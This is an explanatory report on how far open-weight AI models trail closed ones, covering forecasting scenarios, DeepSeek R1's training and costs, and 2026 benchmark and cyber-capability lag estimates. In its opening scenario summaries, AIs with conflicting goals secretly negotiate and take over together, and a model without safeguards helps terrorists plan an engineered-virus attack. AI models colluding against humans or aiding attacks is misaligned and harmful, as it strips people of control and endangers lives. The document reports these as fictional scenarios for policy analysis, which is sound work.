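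The Chinese government allows open models to be published in Take-off but ends publication in Arms Race. In Take-off, its leaders expect influence to come from industrial strength, so they benefit if the world runs on Chinese models, whereas in Arms Race they think AI will decide wars. Whether a fast follower publishes its models therefore depends partly on what its government wants from AI, so it cannot be predicted from technical progress alone.

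Terrorists then use a copy of Sage Medium without safeguards to plan an attack with an engineered virus. The model directs them to a biological design tool and writes the unusual code the tool needs. The group also has a trained biologist and finds a laboratory that makes DNA without checking orders. Intelligence agencies with their own superintelligent AI notice suspicious signals too late to prevent the virus's release, but early enough for a lockdown to stop the outbreak after a few deaths. Kokotajlo also relied on superintelligent surveillance.

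Neither ending depends on this attack. In The Cognitive Revolution, AI makes people rich and healthy while humans gradually lose influence, and rogue AIs compete for computing power. In Loss of Control, many AIs with conflicting goals secretly negotiate and take over together. Open publication helped prevent a monopoly, but having many powerful AIs did not protect people once the AIs could bargain with one another.

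The short lags in Take-off match what some of its writers say in their nonfiction. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues write that open models catch up within a few months. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel put the most powerful open models about 15% behind closed ones in performance and say the gap could keep closing.

### What Plan A would publish

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade in which researchers work on making AI safe and its power spreads widely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, America makes only good choices, while everyone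 else behaves naturally and sometimes tries to thwart it.

Under the first option in the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, every frontier project would publish nearly all of its algorithms, code and documentation. But the authors think developers will probably have to secure model weights once AIs are as capable as top human experts. The public could still use frontier models, which the authors consider perhaps the most important form of transparency.

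This is close to the opposite of an open-weight release today. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes the idea because outsiders could learn which practices are dangerous and get companies to stop them. The threshold at top human experts also seems to leave room for weaker open models, including any that people have already downloaded. One critic who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants a ban on new models but would accept those already in wide use, because he thinks they probably won't contribute to a loss of human control.

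Published research would also end the secrecy that Aschenbrenner's forecast depended on. Anyone could read the methods, and outsiders would mainly lack computing power, so the deal has to control chips.

Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power. A group that gathered all of the remaining 1% would have a twentieth of the computing power of a leader with 20%, OpenBrain's share in *AI 2027*. A training run that took the leader three months would therefore take the group five years. But if published methods became three times as efficient each year, the group could wait a little less than three years and then repeat the run in three months. Chip controls delay outsiders for much longer if algorithmic progress is also slow.

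### Objections to the plan

The critic who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement makes this his main objection. He thinks researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI can run on modest hardware, and that limits on large data centres would then achieve little. He wants governments to share new methods only with researchers who have passed a security check, and to punish anyone who leaks them.

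In the same discussion, one commenter replies that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Another estimates that about 90% of such progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which makes a breakthrough by a small laboratory less likely. However, a third notes that the plan gets most of its progress from more computing power while holding algorithms back. A published breakthrough would therefore make a bigger difference than if researchers had already made the easy improvements.

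One of the plan's authors answers that limiting what researchers can tell each other would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. He is open to stricter limits if governments are willing and can reduce that harm. Another participant warns that even if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could secretly run superintelligent AI and break the deal. Publishing the algorithm would give far more people the same ability. If such an algorithm exists, secrecy looks better than publication, but it would not keep the agreement safe for long.

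Some readers criticise enforcement through chip tracking as a step towards total surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this charge. Whether they are right depends on how large dangerous models are. Governments can track the specialised chips in data centres without looking into anyone's home, but small open models already run on ordinary computers. If a model of that size became dangerous, inspectors would have to look at those computers too.

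Friedman doubts that the system would work even for large clusters. He argues that many of the necessary verification tools do not exist yet, and that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a government a reason to stay in the agreement. Another critical response, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, supports open research but objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. That gap would matter for open models because someone has to decide when a model is too capable for its weights to be public.

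| Scenario | Date in the story | Lag of open models | Who publishes | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A Bright Winter | 2026 to 2029 | No figure; older or smaller models | Several companies | Low prices and wide access |
| Plateau: Decentralised Mayhem | Late 2027 to 2029 | 4 months behind the public frontier | OmniAI | Mass cyberattacks, then a ban above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Big AI: The Agent Economy (online version) | 2027 to 2028 | No figure; slightly worse than closed agents | European and community developers | Customers can leave American suppliers |
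| Big AI: Silicon Blackmail (online version) | 2027 to 2028 | No figure; few open models remain | Few developers | Europe has no good substitute |
| Diplomacy | From early 2029 | No figure; ban above 10²⁷ FLOP | Developers below the limit | Less risk of misuse, but less outside safety research |
| Arms Race | Until the second half of 2026 | No figure for Chinese models; European systems built on them trail by about 9 months | Chinese companies, until the state consortium | Open models drop out of the story |
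| Take-off | 2025 to 2029 | A few months at first; FrontierAI's open model is 5 months behind its internal frontier | UnboundAI and FrontierAI | No American monopoly; a bioterrorist attack |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Superintelligence in 2040 | No figure; developers probably secure weights from top-expert level | Frontier projects publish research | Outsiders know the methods but lack chips |

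## What DeepSeek R1 showed about catching up

The scenarios differ on how long an open-weight developer needs to match a leader. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, so it is a real case to check them against.

### The dates

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), but it did not publish the algorithm and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. The full o1 followed on 5 December. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a stronger successor that it was not yet ready to release. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025.

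| OpenAI's step | Date | Time until R1 | Did R1 match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 130 days | Yes |
| Releases o1 | 5 December 2024 | 46 days | Roughly |
| Announces o3 | 20 December 2024 | 31 days | No |

The 46-day figure understates DeepSeek's lag, because anyone could already see from o1-preview what OpenAI was building. The 130 days between o1-preview and R1 are a better measure of the lag behind the public frontier. That gap of just over four months was short by the standards of the time. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

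R1 did not match o3, so the 31 days between o3's announcement and R1's release do not measure how long DeepSeek took to catch up. DeepSeek's update to R1 on 28 May 2025 brought it back into range of the best closed models. The update came 159 days after OpenAI announced o3, but only 42 days after OpenAI released o3 on 16 April.

DeepSeek had caught up with o1-preview before it published R1's weights. On 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview's release, it put an early version, R1-Lite-Preview, on its chat website and claimed similar performance on mathematics tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes using a model from the R1 series to help train V3, the company's general-purpose model. A scenario therefore needs separate dates for when a follower has a capability and when the public can download a model with it.

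All these figures start from OpenAI's public announcements, so the lag behind the internal frontier was longer by an unknown number of months.

### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. The table adds the scores OpenAI reported when it announced o3.

| Test | R1 | o1 | o3, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (high-school competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% | 96.7% |
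| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% | |
| Codeforces (rating in programming contests) | 2,029 | 2,061 | 2,727 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% | 71.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% | 87.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% | |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% | |

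R1 matched o1 on mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answer. It was clearly behind on factual recall and on one of the two tests of practical software work. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and that it had received little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt takes a long time to evaluate.

The comparison has some weaknesses. DeepSeek had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China and took that model's scores from OpenAI's reports, so nobody ran the two models under identical conditions. DeepSeek also removed training texts that shared a sequence of ten words with a test question, about six million of them in mathematics, but it conceded that this would not catch paraphrases. Users' votes supported the test results, however. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous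 answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025, after an adjustment for writing style.

All these results are now history, and open-weight models have since moved far beyond R1.

### How DeepSeek trained it

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model that had learned to continue text but had no training in answering questions. From this it made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by repeating four steps:

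1. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with a set of tests.
2. It writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning.
3. The program rewards each correct answer. It also gives a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, but it does not judge the reasoning itself.
4. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the 16. It then adjusts the weights so that answers like the better ones become more likely and answers like the worse ones less likely, within limits on how much one step can change the model.

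The last step compares the answers by computing each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and all have the right format. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only if the base model can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

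DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions, and the model generated 16 answers to each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning again. It then used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct worked solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. These stages mostly made the model easier to use. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 46.6% to 83.3%,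 while its AIME score rose by two points and its graduate-level science score fell by four.

### What the reported costs leave out

The $5.576 million training cost that people quoted in January 2025 was for V3. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, and assumed a rent of $2 an hour.

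That sum covers only the final training run, so comparing it with a laboratory's annual budget is misleading. The V3 report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase price of the chips. If an H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips in the cluster that trained V3 would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the reported figure.

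The training that turned V3-Base into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Most of that time went to training R1-Zero, which used 512 chips for 198 hours. DeepSeek released the cost figure later, with the peer-reviewed version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The figure excludes V3-Base and apparently the trial runs on a smaller model, which DeepSeek did on a different type of chip.

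The figure for V3's training run itself is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's size and training data that the run should have taken about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. V3 therefore fit the known relationships between a model's size, its data and the computing power it needs. It was cheap to train largely because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

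### Others can rediscover a secret method within months

Many people concluded from R1 that a laboratory cannot keep a training method to itself for long. OpenAI had hidden both its algorithm and o1's reasoning, but DeepSeek still reached similar results within 130 days of o1-preview's release. DeepSeek was also well prepared, since its researchers had published Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm they used for R1, months before o1-preview came out.

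OpenAI's models may have helped DeepSeek indirectly. DeepSeek noticed that V3-Base's training data included web pages with many answers written by those models, though it says it did not add such text on purpose. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation. But R1-Zero's reinforcement learning needed only questions and a way to check the answers, so copied reasoning cannot fully explain DeepSeek's progress.

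The best reply is that when OpenAI released o1-preview, it gave every competitor the most useful fact, which was that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked and was worth the money. A company that keeps its best model in-house, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, reveals much less. R1 shows how fast a method can spread after a product launch, but it is little help in estimating how long a method stays secret if outsiders do not know it exists.

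The method was also unusually simple. An advance that depends on hundreds of small engineering decisions could take much longer to reproduce, and one case isn't enough to tell which kind is more common. By the time R1 matched o1, OpenAI had already announced o3. A follower can reproduce each method within months and still never catch up if the leader keeps advancing.

DeepSeek published its method along with the weights, which made the task easier for later followers. A single follower that publishes can therefore reveal a leader's secret to everyone else. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* noted that DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine the work before publication in *Nature*, which is rare for an AI company.

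### Reasoning is cheap to add to an existing model

R1's extra training used only about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's. Within a month of the release, small teams had done similar things for far less, using open models as their starting point:

- TinyZero, a project by researchers at Berkeley, used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to play a number game for less than $30.
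- The team behind s1, led from Stanford, fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which cost roughly $20 to rent.
- DeepScaleR, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, cost about $4,500 to train by reinforcement learning. Its developers reported that it beat o1-preview on AIME 2024.

These projects are weaker evidence about catching up than their low costs suggest, because none of the three teams built a broadly capable reasoning model from scratch. Playing TinyZero's game is a very narrow skill, and DeepScaleR is poor at almost everything except school mathematics. The s1 team took its worked solutions from a Google reasoning model. DeepScaleR's developers started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs, so their $4,500 came on top of DeepSeek's spending.

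DeepSeek's own experiments show how much depends on the starting model. When it applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. When it instead fine-tuned a model of the same size on R1's solutions, the score was 72.6%. Copying a large model was the cheap way to get strong reasoning in a small one, but someone first had to pay to train the large model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Nature* version) concludes that reinforcement learning needs hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power.

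Even with these limits, cheap upgrades are a problem for scenarios that assume a published model's capabilities are fixed. A new training method can improve open models that people have already downloaded, even if no developer releases new weights.

R1 also shows a problem with rules based on the size of a training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* puts the training of V3, R1's base model, at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and R1's additional training was small by comparison. The strictest limit on open models in the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios is 10²⁶ FLOP, about 34 times the V3 figure, so a ban at that level would not have stopped R1's release.

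### Had export controls failed?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. After R1, many commentators argued that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient. Investors took R1 as a sign that AI might need fewer chips. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history. The shares had passed their January high by the end of June.

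*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the main evidence for this view. Meta needed 30.84 million hours on H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times as many as DeepSeek needed to train V3 on inferior chips. V3 performed as well as Llama or better. The paper concludes that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing near-frontier models.

That conclusion is sound, but the comparison with Llama overstates DeepSeek's advantage. Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, about eleven times V3's 37 billion, which accounts for most of the difference in chip-hours. Meta also released Llama 3.1 five months before V3. A comparison with the most efficient closed models would be fairer, but their developers do not publish the figures.

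The best-known reply came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in an essay in late January 2025. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by about three-quarters each year, so a much cheaper model was due around then. He expected companies to spend the savings on training better models instead of buying fewer chips, so the company with the most chips would still lead. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it competes with DeepSeek and has supported stricter export controls on chips, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

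The first version of the controls allowed Nvidia to sell the H800, until the United States tightened them in October 2023. V3 therefore shows what a good team could do with chips it could buy legally, but it is a poor test of the later, stricter rules. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

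R1 refutes the claim that chip controls can keep a rival from getting near the public frontier. One training run could not show whether the controls can keep a rival from overtaking the leader or from running as many copies of a model as the leader does.

### What remained of Aschenbrenner's argument

R1 weakened Aschenbrenner's premise that secrecy at the leading laboratories would hold open developers back. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was the kind of unpublished advance he had in mind, and probably the most important one of 2024. Secrecy about it delayed an open-weight developer by about four months.

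His other premise, that computing power separates leaders from followers, still held. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had used about ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for o1, and that the gains were continuing. If more computing power keeps producing better reasoning, followers who know the method will also need the computing power to catch up.

In early 2025, reinforcement learning still used too little compute for a shortage of chips to hold DeepSeek back. The 147,000 chip-hours that R1 needed would have occupied DeepSeek's 2,048-chip cluster for three days. A run ten times as large would have taken a month, which DeepSeek could easily have managed, but a run a thousand times as large would have taken more than eight years. R1 arrived soon after a new method appeared, before anyone had used much compute on it, which is when a follower with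 few chips has its best chance of catching up. As leaders use more compute, a shortage of chips should matter more, unless followers keep finding methods that need less.

### How scenario writers responded

*AI 2027* was nearly finished when R1 came out. The scenario uses R1 to gauge DeepCent's lag but still gives open models little influence on the story.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, defended that view after its release. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he wrote that the scenario puts the leading companies' AIs a year or two ahead of the best open ones, and that this wasn't a bold prediction because it was already true. He argued that since the intelligence explosion also takes only a year or two, open models would be only somewhat better than the best AIs of 2025 when the leaders passed human level, and so would not be an effective check on a superintelligence.

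A lag of one to two years is hard to reconcile with R1, which appeared less than three months before *AI 2027*. Alexander could have been counting from the internal frontier, or thinking of general ability instead of mathematics and programming. Even so, OpenAI would have needed an o1-level model by January 2024 for R1 to be a full year behind. His argument would have been stronger if he had allowed for a lag of a few months and explained why open models would still not matter.

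The Centre for Future Generations changed more, by making a late addition to Take-off. But in July 2025 Özcan and her co-authors still called the recent evidence mixed, because DeepSeek had narrowed the gap while Llama 4, the new open-weight series from the much richer Meta, had fallen short of expectations.

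## How far behind open models are

DeepSeek matched o1-preview in 130 days, but that is a single case. Several organisations have since measured how far open models lag across many models. Their estimates for 2026 range from about three to ten months, depending on what they tested and how they defined catching up.

### Public lag and internal lag

Public lag is the time between a publicly available closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model reaching it. Internal lag is the public lag plus the time the closed model's developer was using it before release.

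OpenAI's o3 is a good example because its dates are known. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. It scores 147.27 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of a model's results on many benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close in December 2025 with 146.46, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed o3 on 27 January 2026 with 148.22. The public lag was 286 days, or just over nine months. OpenAI had o3 for at least 117 days before releasing it, so the internal lag was at least 403 days, or about 13 months. This assumes that the version announced in December was as capable as the one released in April.

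The measured lag depends heavily on the target score. If the target is Kimi K2.5's own score of 148.22, which GPT-5 passed on 7 August 2025, the public lag is only 173 days. Closed models improve in jumps, so raising the target by one point shortens the lag by almost four months. The scores are also uncertain by several points. An average over many models is therefore more informative than any single pair.

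Open developers also delay or restrict access to their models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights later, by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In August, another Chinese developer, Z.ai, let only selected security partners use its new GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai delayed the weights to finish its safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on cyber tasks, so Z.ai had presumably published the weights by then.

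Public lag should run to the day anyone can download the weights. Comparing what two companies can do in-house means subtracting the open developer's own release delay from the internal lag.

### Estimates of general capability

Early estimates were longer and varied more. For example, Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 to 22 months from Epoch. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

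In October 2025, Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag is the time between the best closed model reaching a score and the best open model matching it. Emberson counted an open model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower, so DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months despite scoring a point less. The gap sometimes closed completely, as when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

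In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Emberson found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months so far that year. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples.

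That test is generous to open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The change in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because Epoch used a different procedure each time and four months is well within the earlier estimate's confidence interval.

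The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has found longer lags. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, as similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025.

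CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. A lead of 400 points on its scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance.

Independent writers' measurements disagree even more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models as of June 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many benchmarks. The open model GLM-5.2 scored as well as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released only 3.4 months before. But the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored nine points higher than both. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeated the comparison with Epoch's index and got a noticeably different curve.

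*How far behind are open models* is the most useful of the independent analyses because it separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. For each of nine public and eight private benchmarks, it sets a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open model doing so. This lag is 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. On both sets, it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

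Epoch found that open models lag by about seven months on a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly. The best score on the test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

In August 2025, Epoch estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. So even if the best open model lags the frontier by four months, people may have to wait up to a year to run an equally capable model at home.

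### Estimates of cyber capability

Government testers have looked most closely at hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

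The range reflects two kinds of test. The first has 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In the second, a model attacks a simulated company network. The main exercise has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was behind the cyber frontier even when new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and because a model may stall because it lacks long-term planning rather than hacking skill.

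CAISI separately reached a similar conclusion. It rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as close to those of Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of a little over four months.

Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap. In a joint test by the two agencies, it reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the remaining gap is larger than it looks from the step numbers.

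In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a version of Epoch's index that covers only cyber tasks. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this does not show that the gap had grown since AISI's estimate.

### The report of nine months

By November 2026, some coverage suggested the gap could widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind the frontier. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and argues that tighter limits on access to chips and new defences against distillation will add to it. The nine-month figure is best read as a forecast, because it depends on those restrictions working and the article doesn't name anyone who measured it.

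The same article presents Epoch's October result as a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch's own summary covers only cyber capability and compares GLM-5.3 with closed frontier models in general.

Index scores reported by Tom's Hardware give some evidence that the gap has really widened. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. This 18-point gap is twice the June gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2. However, Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the meantime, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new ones, so part of the increase comes from the new tests.

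| Who measured | Models or period | What they tested | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Composite index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Composite index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall capability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
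| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |
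| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Not stated | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmark matters most. In CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, it and four other leading models all scored between 95% and 100% on three mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on one of them. These tests are saturated, meaning the best models get almost everything right, so the scores can no longer show which model is better. The gaps were much larger on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

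Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI considered it probably the strongest open model for coding, but found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that developers train their models for the public tests. Some test questions may also have ended up in the training data. Epoch suspects that open developers do more of this than closed ones, and warns that its own figures for the lag may therefore be too low.

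The difference between public and private test scores may also have an innocent explanation. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside cloud companies, and *How far behind are open models* points out that faulty set-ups there could lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem on PortBench by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own cloud servers, where it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check the set-up. The gap was still large, so poor hosting cannot explain all of the difference.

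Private benchmarks also have faults. For example, OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, which could make closed models look better than they are. But *How far behind are open models* speculates that the lag on ordinary work could be longer than even the private tests show, because large closed developers get more feedback from paying customers.

A composite index hides large differences between skills. The day after Kimi K3's launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest American models, in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Yet Kimi K3 reached only step 17 of the simulated attack, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

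GLM-5.3 shows a similar contrast within one field. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. On Epoch's cyber index, which combines several tests, it was six to seven months behind. Results on long tasks, where the lags tend to be greater, are more useful for forecasting when an open model could carry out a whole cyberattack. AI research also consists of long tasks. According to a reader of *How far behind are open models*, the research group METR found in November 2025 that a Kimi K2 model could complete about half of the tasks that take a person about an hour. That matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier.

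Most estimates measure how many months have passed since the release of the closed model that today's best open model matches. They do not show how long open developers will need to match today's best closed model. If a closed developer makes a large advance, the full delay appears in these estimates only once an open model catches up. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it cautions that its estimate does not predict when open models will repeat them. On ExploitBench, where models turn known flaws into working attacks, CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

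Open models are more competitive than their lag suggests because they are cheaper to run. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5 on tasks that both could solve every time. At advertised prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so a user could run the open model about 45 times for the price of one attempt with the closed one. Extra attempts help if the model sometimes finds a correct answer and the user can recognise it, but they help little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

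The savings are smaller near the frontier. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Hindustan Times reported average costs from Artificial Analysis of $0.04 for DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Fable. The models ran the same tasks but did not solve them equally well, so AISI's comparison is fairer.

### Models that the public cannot use

All the estimates so far compare open models with closed models that outsiders could use or testers could examine. Epoch AI warns that closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. In several cases from 2026, this widened the gap between developers' best internal models and the best public ones.

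Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, so CAISI's scores are a rare measure of how far it was ahead of the models most people could use. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, far above the 40.7% of GPT-5.5, the best of the publicly released models that CAISI tested. But it led by only two points on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 beat it on a set of hacking puzzles. Because Mythos Preview was well ahead at one dangerous skill and about level at others, its lead can't be expressed as a single number of months.

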